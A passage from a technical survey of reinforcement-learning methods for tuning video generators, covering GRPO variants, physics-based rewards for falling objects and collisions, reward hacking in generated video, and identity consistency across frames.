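3. The program subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the video's advantage, $A_i$.
4. Training makes the denoising steps behind above-average videos more likely and those behind below-average videos less likely.

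$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,\,t}\min\!\Big(A_i\,\rho_{t,i},\;A_i\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{t,i},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\Big)\right]$$

- $J$ is the quantity that training maximises, and $T$ is the number of denoising steps. The sum covers every step $t$ of every video $i$.
- $\rho_{t,i}$ is the probability of step $t$ of video $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that made the video.
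- The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. Xue and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001.

Suppose the generator makes four videos of the woman pouring water, and a reward model scores their motion. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.255.

| Video | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water hangs in the air | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |
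| The water misses the glass | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| The glass fills, but the jug stays full | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The water pours correctly | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 |

Training makes the steps that produced the fourth video more likely. Once a step's probability has risen by 0.01%, the clipped objective no longer rewards raising it further in that update. Training makes the steps that produced the first two videos less likely, with the same limit on how far it rewards lowering their probabilities. The third video has no effect of its own.

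Comparing videos generated from the same prompt prevents easy prompts from dominating. DDPO, the earlier method that InstructVideo and VADER outperformed, compares scores across prompts, so a mediocre video for an easy prompt can count as a success.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the reward model. Scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.505 and 0.509 would give the same four advantages, although the differences are a hundred times smaller and might be noise.

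Training also applies a single advantage to all of a video's denoising steps, so it treats early steps that produce a good pour the same as late steps that produce a deformed hand. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this credit assignment problem as severe for visual generators.

DanceGRPO leaves out the KL penalty, because Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it.

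### Why flow sampling must be random

Ordinary flow-matching generation is deterministic. The prompt and the starting noise fix the whole video, so training has no alternative denoising steps to make more or less likely. DanceGRPO also starts all videos for a prompt from the same noise, so with deterministic steps they would be identical and every score would equal the mean.

Xue and colleagues therefore add a little fresh noise at each step. In the notation used for Flow-DPO, a step of size $\Delta$ becomes

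$$z_{t-\Delta}=z_t-\Delta\,v_\theta-\frac{\eta^2\Delta}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta+\eta\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi$$

- $z_t-\Delta v_\theta$ is the ordinary deterministic step.
- $\xi$ is fresh random noise, and $\eta$ sets its strength.
- $\hat\epsilon_\theta=z_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise already in the latent. Removing slightly more of it compensates for the fresh noise, so that the latent has the right overall amount at each stage.

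The next latent now follows a bell curve around a mean $\mu_\theta$, which is everything in the formula except the last term. The logarithm of its probability is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{\|z_{t-\Delta}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\eta^2\Delta}$$

To make a good step more likely, training moves the mean towards the latent that the step produced.

DanceGRPO uses $\eta=0.3$. With 25 equal steps, each step would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 1 for the starting noise. In tests on the image generator FLUX, smaller values of $\eta$ gave much worse results, probably because the samples in each group differed too little. Larger values sometimes made the tuned model produce noisy images. For the final evaluation, Xue and colleagues went back to deterministic sampling.

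### The cost of a group

Generating eight videos at 50 steps each takes 400 denoising steps for a single prompt, before any scoring or learning. Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplifies the difference. This doubles the total to 800 network passes.

DanceGRPO generates twelve samples for each of 32 prompts per iteration. For the video generator HunyuanVideo, which uses 25 denoising steps per video, that is 384 videos and 9,600 steps. To save computation, the update uses a random 60% of the steps. In a test on a version of HunyuanVideo that makes still images, the first 30% of steps mattered most, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all steps.

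The HunyuanVideo experiments used 64 H800 GPUs and videos of only 480 by 480 pixels. Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo without guidance, but SkyReels-I2V, a model that animates a starting image, needed guidance to produce acceptable samples. Guidance roughly doubled memory use for SkyReels-I2V, and training stayed stable only when they reduced updates per iteration from four to one.

GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward. Xue and colleagues showed this by training Stable Diffusion with a reward of 1 for images that scored above a fixed threshold and 0 for the rest. Later work on physics relies on this to use rewards based on fixed measurements. But a pass-or-fail reward provides no training signal when every sample in a group passes or every sample fails.

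If the reward is differentiable, GRPO has only a small advantage over methods that use the reward's gradient. On Stable Diffusion, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, while ReFL, a reward-gradient method, reached 0.357. DDPO reached 0.297 and an online version of DPO only 0.241. This makes ByteDance's choice of reward gradients for Seedance 1.0 easier to understand, since a company that can fit the gradients into memory loses little performance by using them.

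### Gains on the reward and gains elsewhere

DanceGRPO tuned HunyuanVideo on two of VideoReward's three scores, visual quality and motion quality, and dropped the third, text alignment, because it was unstable. Visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85, reported as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages mean little because the zero point of VideoReward's scores is arbitrary, so only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every motion score would leave the rankings unchanged but reduce the 181% gain to 22%.

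These gains were measured with the reward used in training. The independent evidence is a human study with 200 prompts for HunyuanVideo and 200 for SkyReels-I2V, in which artists consistently preferred the tuned models. Xue and colleagues don't say whether the artists knew which model had made each video.

DanceGRPO's image experiments show more clearly why the distinction matters. DanceGRPO tuned FLUX on the preference model HPSv2.1, either alone or together with CLIP's score for how well an image fits its prompt. The training did not use PickScore, another preference model, or GenEval, which tests whether requested objects appear correctly.

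| Generator | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Trained on HPSv2.1 alone, the generator scored higher on that reward but became worse at drawing what users asked for. PickScore also rose, so checking a second preference model would not have revealed the problem. Both models were trained on people's choices between images and may miss the same errors. The same tuning raised Stable Diffusion's GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521, so the result depends on the generator.

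Adding CLIP as a reward reduced the HPSv2.1 gain but improved the GenEval score. DanceGRPO sums the advantages from each reward instead of the raw scores. HPSv2.1 scores often differ by a few hundredths and VideoReward scores by whole points, so differences in a raw sum would come almost entirely from VideoReward.

### Reward hacking in video

A reward model is most reliable on videos like those it learned from. Training pushes the generator towards whatever scores highest, which may include unfamiliar videos that the reward model misjudges. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes visual generators as especially prone to exploiting such errors. Video creates more opportunities for this, because a reward model may see only some of the frames, and steady motion can conflict with lively motion. Li and colleagues add that reliable judgements of motion are scarce and expensive, so developers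 rely on learned evaluators that may be biased.

Researchers have documented several forms:

- Unnatural surfaces: models tuned by Xue and colleagues on HPSv2.1 alone produced images with an "oily" look. Adding the CLIP reward made them more natural.
- Lost variety: after tuning, different starting noise tended to produce similar images. The missing KL penalty may have contributed.
- Unstable video training: giving each video for a prompt different starting noise led to reward hacking in HunyuanVideo, which is why DanceGRPO shares the noise. With different noise, a high score may partly reflect a lucky start.
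- Slow motion: *Seedance 1.5 pro* reports that several leading generators slow movement down to look more stable, at the expense of expressiveness. This observation concerns finished products and doesn't establish that reward tuning was the cause.

Rewarding large movements carries the opposite risk of exaggerated motion. Seedance 1.0's motion model also penalises visual errors, which is meant to limit this. Developers can catch some of these faults by measuring qualities outside the reward, but a measure is no longer an independent check once it influences later tuning.

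### Rewards with a ceiling

An ordinary reward doesn't specify a score at which optimization should stop. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for narrow attributes such as an oil-painting style or a muscular build. Its method changes both how the reward model learns and how strongly training optimizes the generator for the reward model's score.

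The reward model learns from real images or videos that either have the attribute or lack it. Real examples can differ from anything the generator makes, so Weng and colleagues generate pairs from the same prompt and noise, one with the attribute requested and one without. They use these pairs to find which real examples resemble the generator's output, and adjust how often each type appears in training. They also add real examples with similar content but opposite labels, such as an oil portrait and a photographic portrait. Otherwise, if every oil painting in the data showed a landscape and every photograph showed a face, the reward model might learn to detect landscapes instead of oil painting.

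The second part puts an upper limit on the reward. Weng and colleagues estimate a target score from real examples that have the attribute, then transform the reward so that increases count for less and less as it approaches and passes the target. For example, if the target is 4 and the transformed reward is $-\log(1+e^{4-r})$, raising $r$ from 2 to 3 adds 0.81, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.08.

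Standard GRPO would largely undo this because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales small differences back up, as in the earlier example with closely spaced scores. The team's version of GRPO instead uses a scale that stays fixed within each stage of training.

Weng and colleagues report that adding the ceiling to VADER gave a better balance between the attribute and visual quality. Their version of GRPO strengthened the attribute more than standard GRPO did and leaked less into neutral prompts, so a generator tuned towards oil paintings was less likely to produce one when the prompt didn't ask for it. Leakage is a useful measure because a reward for the attribute cannot detect it. But a ceiling only limits how far training exploits a faulty reward, since the generator can still exploit errors below the target. A target is also harder to set for natural motion than for an oil-painting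 style, because the right amount of movement depends on the scene.

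## Falling objects: rewarding agreement with physical law

Most rewards for motion rely on human taste because nobody can say exactly how far a dancer's arm should move in the next second, for example. But gravity determines where a dropped cup should be at every moment after release, so a program can compare the cup's position in a video with the correct one. Researchers call a reward computed by a fixed rule or measurement a verifiable reward. Falling objects are therefore a good test of whether such rewards teach a generator physics or only one kind of trajectory.

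### Filming things as they drop

*PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for falling objects. The generator receives one picture of an object hanging in mid-air and has to show it falling and hitting whatever lies below. About 15 volunteers hung household objects on thin wire in places such as kitchens, offices and parks, then filmed the drops at 120 frames per second with phones on tripods. The 361 clips begin at the moment of release. The set-up ensures that the object starts at rest, only gravity acts on it, and the camera stays still, conditions that a single picture can't show.

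To score a generated video, the PISA team outlined the object in every frame with SAM 2, a network that follows a chosen object through a video. They then compared the outlines with those in the real clip, using three measures:

- Trajectory error: the average distance between the centres of the two outlines.
- Chamfer distance: how far the points inside each outline lie from the nearest point inside the other, which also picks up errors in shape.
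- Overlap (intersection over union): the area that the outlines share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the object is somewhere else.

The team tested eight generators, including OpenAI's first Sora and two versions of Kling. The prompts asked for a video that obeys the laws of physics, but in many of the results the object hung motionless, and in some it rose.

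To address the problem, the team first fine-tuned Open-Sora, an open video generator, on 5,000 simulated two-second clips of scanned household objects falling from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. They made the clips with Kubric, a program that combines a physics engine with a renderer. Larger training sets brought no further gain. Pre-training was essential, since a version whose denoising network started from random weights did much worse on the same data.

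A second, reward-based stage built on VADER, but scored each generated clip against the simulator's correct version of the same drop and sent the gradient back through all the denoising steps. The team tried three rewards separately: overlap between outlines, agreement in optical flow (how far each part of the picture shifts between frames), and agreement in estimated depth. In the terms of Li and colleagues' survey of post-training, the earlier fine-tuning would be implicit alignment, because nothing evaluates the model's own output, and the reward stage would be explicit alignment.

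| Generator | Trajectory error, real clips | Overlap, real clips | Trajectory error, new simulated objects | Overlap, new simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| Kling 1.5 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.132 | 0.029 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.138 | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Open-Sora before tuning | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuned on simulated drops | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
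| … then overlap reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| … then optical-flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| … then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain. Each reward then improved roughly what it measured, sometimes while making something else worse. On new simulated objects, the optical-flow reward brought the object's centre closer to the right place but nearly halved the overlap. Objects in the tuned model's videos still blurred at times or disappeared after a collision.

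The tuned model performed worse outside its training conditions. The team dropped simulated objects from up to 2.5 metres and placed them up to five metres from the camera, compared with 1.5 and three metres in training. Trajectory error rose only from 0.036 to 0.044, but overlap fell from 0.155 to 0.049. The error in landing time roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, which is large for a two-metre fall that lasts only 0.64 seconds. A model that had learned the law of gravity, and how distance changes the appearance of a fall, should have stayed accurate at these heights and distances.

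A further experiment gives a more favourable picture of individual falls. The height of a falling object in the image is

$$y(t)=\frac{f}{Z}\left(Y_0-\tfrac12 g t^2\right)$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length, $Z$ the distance to the object, $Y_0$ its starting height and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A small box nearby and a large box far away can look identical in the first picture, but the large one takes longer to land. The team trained a model on such ambiguous pictures and generated 128 videos from each of 50 of them. The landing time in a video implies a distance and a height, and the object's path generally matched a real fall from there. However, the spread of landing times differed from the correct one for all 50 pictures. Each fall was plausible, but the model produced the possible falls in the wrong proportions. This hardly matters in a film, but it does matter if someone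 uses the generator to simulate what might happen.

### Free fall, frame by frame

PISA's rewards need a correct video to compare with. A law of motion offers another kind of check. Take an object dropped from rest and filmed at 16 frames a second. Between successive frames it falls 1.92, 5.75, 9.58 and 13.41 centimetres. Each step is 3.83 centimetres longer than the one before, because the second difference in position equals the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time between frames:

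$$9.81\times\left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^2\approx 0.038\ \text{metres}$$

A video, however, shows distances in pixels, not centimetres. If a metre spans 200 pixels, the object falls about 7.7 pixels farther in each frame than in the one before. Doubling the camera's distance halves that increase. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a fall filmed from a sixth of the distance would show the same motion in the picture. Without knowing the scale of the scene, a program can check that the acceleration is constant but not that it is 9.81 metres per second squared.

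Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, turned this check into a training method called NewtonRewards. It covers five motions: free fall, a horizontal throw, a throw at an angle, and sliding down or up a ramp. In each of them a steady force produces a constant acceleration. RAFT, the network that VBench uses to measure dynamic degree, estimates the optical flow $\phi_t$ from frame $t$ to the next, which stands in for velocity. Training then lowers the residual

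$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{kinematic}}=\left\|\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}\right\|^2$$

which measures how much the acceleration changes. For the first three steps of the fall above, the expression inside the bars is $9.58-2\times5.75+1.92=0$.

An object that hangs in the air also gets a perfect score of zero, since its acceleration is constantly zero, as does one that drifts sideways at a steady speed or accelerates towards the ceiling at a constant rate. A fall in slow motion also scores zero, because at quarter speed each step grows by a sixteenth as much, but still by a constant amount.

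Le and colleagues therefore added a second term. V-JEPA 2, a newer version of the video network that VADER used, turns the generated clip and a simulated reference clip into features, and training penalises the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{mass}}=\frac1T\sum_t\left\|z_t^{\text{gen}}-z_t^{\text{sim}}\right\|^2$$

They call this a mass-conservation reward, but mass cancels out of the acceleration in all five motions. In practice, the reward checks that the object is still there and looks right. This part of the reward also needs a correct video, as PISA does, so the method doesn't rely on the physical law alone.

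### Does the rule carry over?

The experiments started from Open-Sora, fine-tuned on 50,000 simulated clips. The table gives errors on new clips with the same ranges of heights, speeds and angles as in training. Velocity and acceleration errors measure how much the object's movement differs from the simulator's.

| Training | Trajectory error | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
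| Fine-tuning only | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| PISA's optical-flow reward | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.280 | 2.72 |
| NewtonRewards | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |
| NewtonRewards without the mass term | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |

NewtonRewards did best on three of these measures, but the version without the mass term had the smallest acceleration error. That version had learned the motionless solution, with its average speed falling from 0.102 to 0.034 and the object vanishing in some videos. This is reward hacking, and it was not visible in the acceleration error. With the mass term, the average speed was 0.071, 30% lower than before. Le and colleagues don't give the speed in the correct videos alongside these figures, so the drop could be a correction or a milder form of the same shortcut.

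In conditions that the reward training had not included, such as steeper ramps and faster throws, NewtonRewards lowered the velocity error from 0.423 to 0.382 and the acceleration error from 6.15 to 5.16. The errors remain well above those in familiar conditions, though faster motion would make them larger in any case.

On PISA's 361 real clips, NewtonRewards reduced the trajectory error only from 0.172 to 0.170 and the acceleration error from 18.4 to 18.2. PISA's own tuned models had trajectory errors of 0.067 to 0.076 on those clips, and Open-Sora scored 0.175 with no physics training. If the two papers measure the error on the same scale, training with 50,000 simulated clips and a law of motion barely reduced the error on real drops, while training on PISA's 5,000 clips more than halved it. PISA's simulated cameras matched the range of heights and distances in the real footage, whereas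 NewtonRewards used a fixed side view. This similarity between the training and test scenes may have mattered more than including a law of motion in training.

The law also covers only some kinds of motion. A pendulum's acceleration changes throughout its swing, and a bounce changes an object's acceleration abruptly. Even in the free-fall clips, a fall from a height of 0.5 to 1.5 metres lasts only five to nine of the 32 frames. If the object then hits the floor, the residual penalises a correct landing. A generator trained this way learns a smooth kind of trajectory that fits many falls and throws, which is useful but much less than learning mechanics in general.

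### Collisions and pendulums

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, dealt with changing forces by going back to recorded outcomes. Their clips show collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. The generator sees the first five frames, which reveal how fast things are already moving, and has to continue the video. SAM 2 then tracks each marked object, and the reward is

$$R=-\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{t}w_t\left\|p_{t,s}^{\text{real}}-p_{t,s}^{\text{gen}}\right\|$$

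where $p_{t,s}$ is the position of object $s$ in frame $t$, $N$ is the number of objects and $T$ the number of frames. The weight $w_t$ is 3 in a frame where objects collide, 2 in the frames next to it and 1 elsewhere. A sudden jump in acceleration marks a collision. Although the paper describes this as enforcing collision rules, the reward contains no law of collisions. It measures the distance from what happened in one real video.

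Training used GRPO with 20 attempts at each continuation. In hard cases all 20 were poor, so ranking them did little to improve the generator. When a group's average error exceeded a threshold, the program added ordinary training on the real video until the generator could produce attempts worth comparing.

On about 50 test videos, fine-tuning alone left an average trajectory error of 46.3. Adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 17.3, and adding the switch to imitation reduced it further to 15.0. This is the paper's best evidence that a measured reward adds something that more examples don't. The collision weights had little effect on the error, which was 15.4 with equal weights, although Zhang and colleagues show an example in which only the weighted version handled a collision properly.

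The tuned model also made errors that its reward does not penalise because they don't affect the path of the tracked object. Balls changed colour after a collision, and an extra ball appeared in one clip. Zhang and colleagues add that the reward does not depend on what a video depicts, and that accurate motion could make a fabricated accident more convincing.

### Rewarding what a video model can predict

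For pouring water or a crumpling paper bag, there is no short formula and often no matching real clip. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, used a learned predictor instead. Like one of VADER's rewards, their WMReward measures how well a V-JEPA network can predict a video. V-JEPA 2 is a latent world model, meaning that it predicts how a scene develops in terms of learned features, not pixels. WMReward works as follows:

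1. V-JEPA 2 sees a short stretch of a generated video, for instance eight frames, and predicts the features of the next eight.
2. It then processes the whole stretch, including the frames that it had to predict.
3. The program compares the predicted features $\hat z_k$ with the actual ones $z_k$, moves along the video and repeats.

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\cos(\hat z_k,z_k)$$

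Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of positions, and the cosine is 1 when the features point in the same direction. (The paper prints $1-\cos$, which measures surprise, but describes the reward as higher when the prediction is closer.)

All weights stay fixed. The generator makes 16 videos for one request, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also use the gradient of the reward to steer each video during generation, which takes about five times as long.

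The main test was Physics-IQ, a benchmark of real events. A generator receives either three seconds of real video or only the last frame of that clip, and produces the next five seconds. The score combines four comparisons with what really happened: where things moved, when they moved there, how much they moved and how closely the pixels match. The table shows the score for ordinary generation and for the best of 16 videos according to three judges. Two of the judges, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, are general vision-language models that answered yes or no to whether the video was physically plausible.

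| Generator and input | Ordinary | Chosen by Qwen2.5-VL | Chosen by Qwen3-VL | Chosen by WMReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, one frame | 29.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan2.2, one frame | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2, one frame | 42.3 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGI-1, three seconds | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

Adding steering brought MAGI-1 to 62.0 from three seconds of video. Choosing with Qwen2.5-VL gave worse results than not choosing. This is a concern for *Diffusion-DRF*, which relies on the same model but gives it more specific questions and a real video for comparison.

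WMReward could favour stillness, as VADER's V-JEPA reward could, but it did more than make videos stiller on Physics-IQ. When MAGI-1 was given one frame, its score for whether movement occurs in the right place at the right time rose from 0.146 to 0.239, which still videos could not achieve. Viewers noticed a smaller difference, judging the steered and selected MAGI-1 continuations more physically plausible in 54.9% of comparisons, excluding ties.

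V-JEPA 2 doesn't take the prompt as input, so WMReward can give a high score to a physically plausible video that doesn't match it. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of text prompts about interacting solids and liquids, selecting videos with WMReward raised the share of MAGI-1's videos that passed an automatic physics check from 25.0% to 32.8%. The share that matched the prompt fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. Yuan and colleagues also found that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

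Other projects from 2026 use V-JEPA differently. According to *VR-JEPA* (2026), Off-Manifold Refinement uses the gradient of V-JEPA's prediction error to correct a video during generation, and PhysVideoGenerator feeds predicted V-JEPA features into the generator.

### Will scale supply the physics?

One view is that generators will learn physics from more video and larger networks, much as they learned lighting and perspective. Progress on Physics-IQ supports this. From a single frame, the first Sora scored 10.0 and Sora 2 scored 42.3, while Wan2.1 scored 20.9 and Wan2.2 scored 38.3. V-JEPA 2 also supports it, having learned to recognise plausible motion without being given any equations. WMReward's results suggest that generators can already produce better physics than a single attempt shows. And PISA's fine-tuning worked with so few clips only because the model had already learned most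 of what it needed in pre-training.

The opposing view is that imitation rewards the wrong thing, because a generator can reproduce almost every pixel of a scene correctly and still put the one moving object in the wrong place. Li and colleagues argue from PISA's failures that physically accurate generators will need a further stage of training after pre-training. Le and colleagues add that neither human raters nor vision-language models can check precisely whether a video obeys a physical law, so the reward has to measure it.

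PhysRVG's comparison of two sizes of Wan2.2 shows why each side can find support. It uses VideoPhy-2, a benchmark of physical common sense in videos of actions, alongside the trajectory error from its own clips:

| Generator | VideoPhy-2, physical common sense | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 5B | 0.21 | 162.8 |
| Wan2.2, 14B | 0.34 | 162.4 |
| Kling 2.5 | 0.41 | 103.2 |
| MAGI-1 | 0.38 | 113.4 |
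| PhysRVG | 0.44 | 15.0 |

Videos from the larger Wan2.2 model look considerably more plausible than those from the smaller one, but their objects follow the true path no more closely. PhysRVG is only slightly ahead of Kling 2.5, a commercial model, in plausibility but far ahead in accuracy. Its lead in accuracy is partly due to the set-up, since PhysRVG was trained on similar clips and was given five frames, while Kling and Wan2.2 had to estimate the initial speed from one. Even so, realistic appearance and physical correctness are clearly different, and a benchmark that measures one can't replace a benchmark that measures the other.

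Neither view is established yet. The gains of commercial models don't settle the question, because their developers may have added physics training of their own, and these tests from early 2026 don't include newer products such as Seedance 2.0. Explicit rewards have so far worked best for a few rigid objects with a known path. Simulators cover more situations, but PISA's error was still more than twice as high on real clips as on simulated ones. The results favour combining broad pre-training, to cover the variety of the world, with measured rewards where a particular kind of motion must be accurate.

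### When the motion should be impossible

Many users request videos that break physical law, such as a cartoon character who runs off a cliff and hangs in the air before falling, or a wizard's teapot that floats across the kitchen. A generator that makes the teapot fall has failed to follow the prompt, even if the fall is physically accurate. Physical plausibility is therefore an alignment objective only when the user wants the video to obey physical law.

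PISA, NewtonRewards and PhysRVG tested only scenes that should follow ordinary physics, so their results don't show whether tuned generators can still depict anything else. A developer could adapt Weng and colleagues' oil-painting leakage test to check whether a generator tuned on falling objects can still depict the teapot floating. Rewards that depend on a recording are of little help in training for such prompts, because there is no real footage of a levitating teapot.

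## Identity-GRPO: keeping people and events consistent in longer videos

A person in a generated video can move in a physically realistic way and still turn into someone else partway through. With several people in the scene, the generator may also give one of them another's face. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-GRPO*, used GRPO to reduce these errors in two existing generators, VACE and Phantom. Both take a prompt and photographs of people, and should put those people into the video. The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, found that these generators often favour the overall composition over individual faces. For example, given a prompt for two people dancing in step in different outfits, a generator may coordinate the dance well but swap the dancers' features.

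### Why a face-similarity score is not enough

The obvious reward is face similarity measured with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of the same person's face usually point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them measures similarity. A program could compare the face in every frame with the reference photograph and average the scores.

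But the embedding also changes with pose, lighting and expression. When the woman with the jug turns to the boy, her profile matches a frontal photograph less well. *AnyID* (2026) points out that one picture doesn't determine how a face looks from other angles, so the generator has to infer those views and the face often drifts. According to *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, the paper behind IPRO, identity is also harder to keep when people move or change expression a lot, especially if their faces are small.

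Because of the same sensitivity to pose, a video that pastes the photograph's face into every frame, with the pose and expression unchanged, gets a very high score. Meng and colleagues call this the "copy-and-paste" effect, and *GroupVideo* (2026) lists stiff, static motion of this kind among the faults of existing multi-person methods.

If a passer-by hides the woman's face completely, a program that compares only neighbouring frames loses the link between her face before and after she is hidden. It also misses gradual drift. *MBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well video models remember what they have shown, therefore samples 32 frames, follows each person through them, and compares every face with the average of that person's embeddings. Suppose the embedding turns by two degrees from each sample to the next, always in the same direction. Neighbouring faces have a similarity of 0.999,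 but the first and last have only 0.47. The average similarity to the mean embedding is 0.95, so this measure reflects the drift only slightly.

A score based on matching faces to reference photographs can miss swapped identities. If two women exchange faces halfway through a video, every frame still contains one face that matches each photograph. *UMO* (2025), a method for still images, reduces confusion between people by matching all the faces in a picture to all the references at once. If a program repeated this matching separately in every frame of a video, the swap would not lower the score. The program also has to track each body, so that it can detect when the woman in the red coat has the wrong face.

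### Learning identity from comparisons

Meng and colleagues instead trained a reward model on comparisons of whole videos. They started with real clips showing at most three people with clear frontal faces, cut the people out, and used an image editor to redraw them from other angles, so copying a reference's pose no longer gives a good match to the original clip. Five generators then made videos from the references and prompts.

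Identity-GRPO formed 10,000 video pairs automatically. In some, a real video was preferred to a generated one by default, as in RealDPO. In others, vision-language models voted for one of two generated videos. Three annotators judged each of another 5,000 pairs and could call a tie. Identity-GRPO discarded pairs in which one video matched the prompt much better than the other. Annotators had to choose the video that better preserved identity, but their guidelines also mentioned visual quality and prompt match, so the labels may partly reflect those.

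The reward model is a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, trained with the same formula for ties as VideoReward. A first version, trained only on human labels, filtered the automatic pairs, keeping the 48% where its predictions matched the automatic preferences. Final training began with these pairs and gradually moved to the human labels. The table shows accuracy on a separate human-labelled test set of 500 samples.

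| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All automatic pairs | 66.4% |
| Filtered automatic pairs | 78.5% |
| Human pairs | 85.3% |
| Human pairs and all automatic pairs | 81.2% |
| Human and filtered pairs, mixed at random | 87.7% |
| Human and filtered pairs, moving gradually to human | 89.0% |

ArcFace reached 77.2% on the same test, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reached 65.7%. Most of the reward model's lead over ArcFace comes from the 5,000 human labels. The automatic pairs added less than four points after filtering and lowered the score without it.

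### Changes to GRPO, and the results

GRPO can only learn from differences within a group, and reference photographs make the faces in a group's videos more alike. Meng and colleagues therefore gave each video different starting noise. Different noise had led to reward hacking in DanceGRPO, but in Identity-GRPO it gave VACE an identity score of 3.099, compared with 2.718 with shared noise.

A vision-language model also rewrote the prompts to describe the people in the photographs accurately. When a prompt conflicted with a photograph, VACE tended to follow the prompt while Phantom tended to follow the photograph, and the reward model couldn't score the results sensibly. Each update used 16 groups of eight videos because training with four groups was unstable. To make 128 videos per update practical on eight A100 GPUs, the team reduced each video to 33 frames of 416 by 240 pixels. At 16 frames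 a second, each video lasts about two seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to turn away, disappear behind someone else and return.

Tuning raised the reward model's average score from 2.606 to 3.099 for VACE and from 3.809 to 4.056 for Phantom. The paper reports these as gains of 18.9% and 6.5%, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* repeats the first figure as an improvement in identity consistency. Like DanceGRPO's percentages, these depend on an arbitrary zero point. Under the formula for ties, VACE's gain of 0.493 means a 25% chance that people prefer the tuned video, an 11% chance that they prefer the original, and a 64% chance of a tie. If ties are excluded, the tuned video wins 69% of the time for VACE and 60% for Phantom. Participants in the user study chose the tuned versions 76% and 63% of the time, fairly close to these rough estimates.

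The user study is the only independent check, since the reward model that guided training also produced the scores. Meng and colleagues don't report how much the people in the videos moved, so the tuned generators may have preserved faces partly by moving them less. The reward measures only resemblance, so it works the same whether or not the person agreed to appear.

### The trade-off between identity and motion

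In *Motion by Queries*, Atzmon, Gal and colleagues (2024) investigated why identity and motion conflict inside a generator. They experimented on attention, the mechanism that lets each patch of a frame draw information from other patches. Each patch has a query, a list of numbers that determines which patches it draws on. In image models, queries mainly encode the image's layout.

The researchers recorded the queries from one video and inserted them while generating another. Inserting them at more denoising steps made the new video copy the original's movement more closely. When both videos showed a horse, the new horse also had the white spot on the original's back. When the new prompt asked for a giraffe, mainly the movement carried over. Queries in these video models therefore carry information about both motion and identity, which makes it hard to adjust one without changing the other.

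Atzmon and colleagues then tried to keep one character the same across five separate shots. Letting the shots share attention features made the character consistent but reduced or synchronised the movement, so that a dog turned its head at the same moment in every shot. To restore the movement, they inserted queries from ordinary, independently generated shots in the early steps. In later steps they kept only the way features moved between frames. They tested the method on 30 sets of five shots:

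| Generator | Consistency across shots | Dynamic degree | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 63.2 | 29.3 | 28.7 |
| … with their method | 68.8 | 20.0 | 27.7 |
| T2V-Turbo-v2 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 28.6 |
| … with their method | 67.3 | 62.0 | 27.4 |
| VSTAR | 83.9 | 90.7 | 19.8 |

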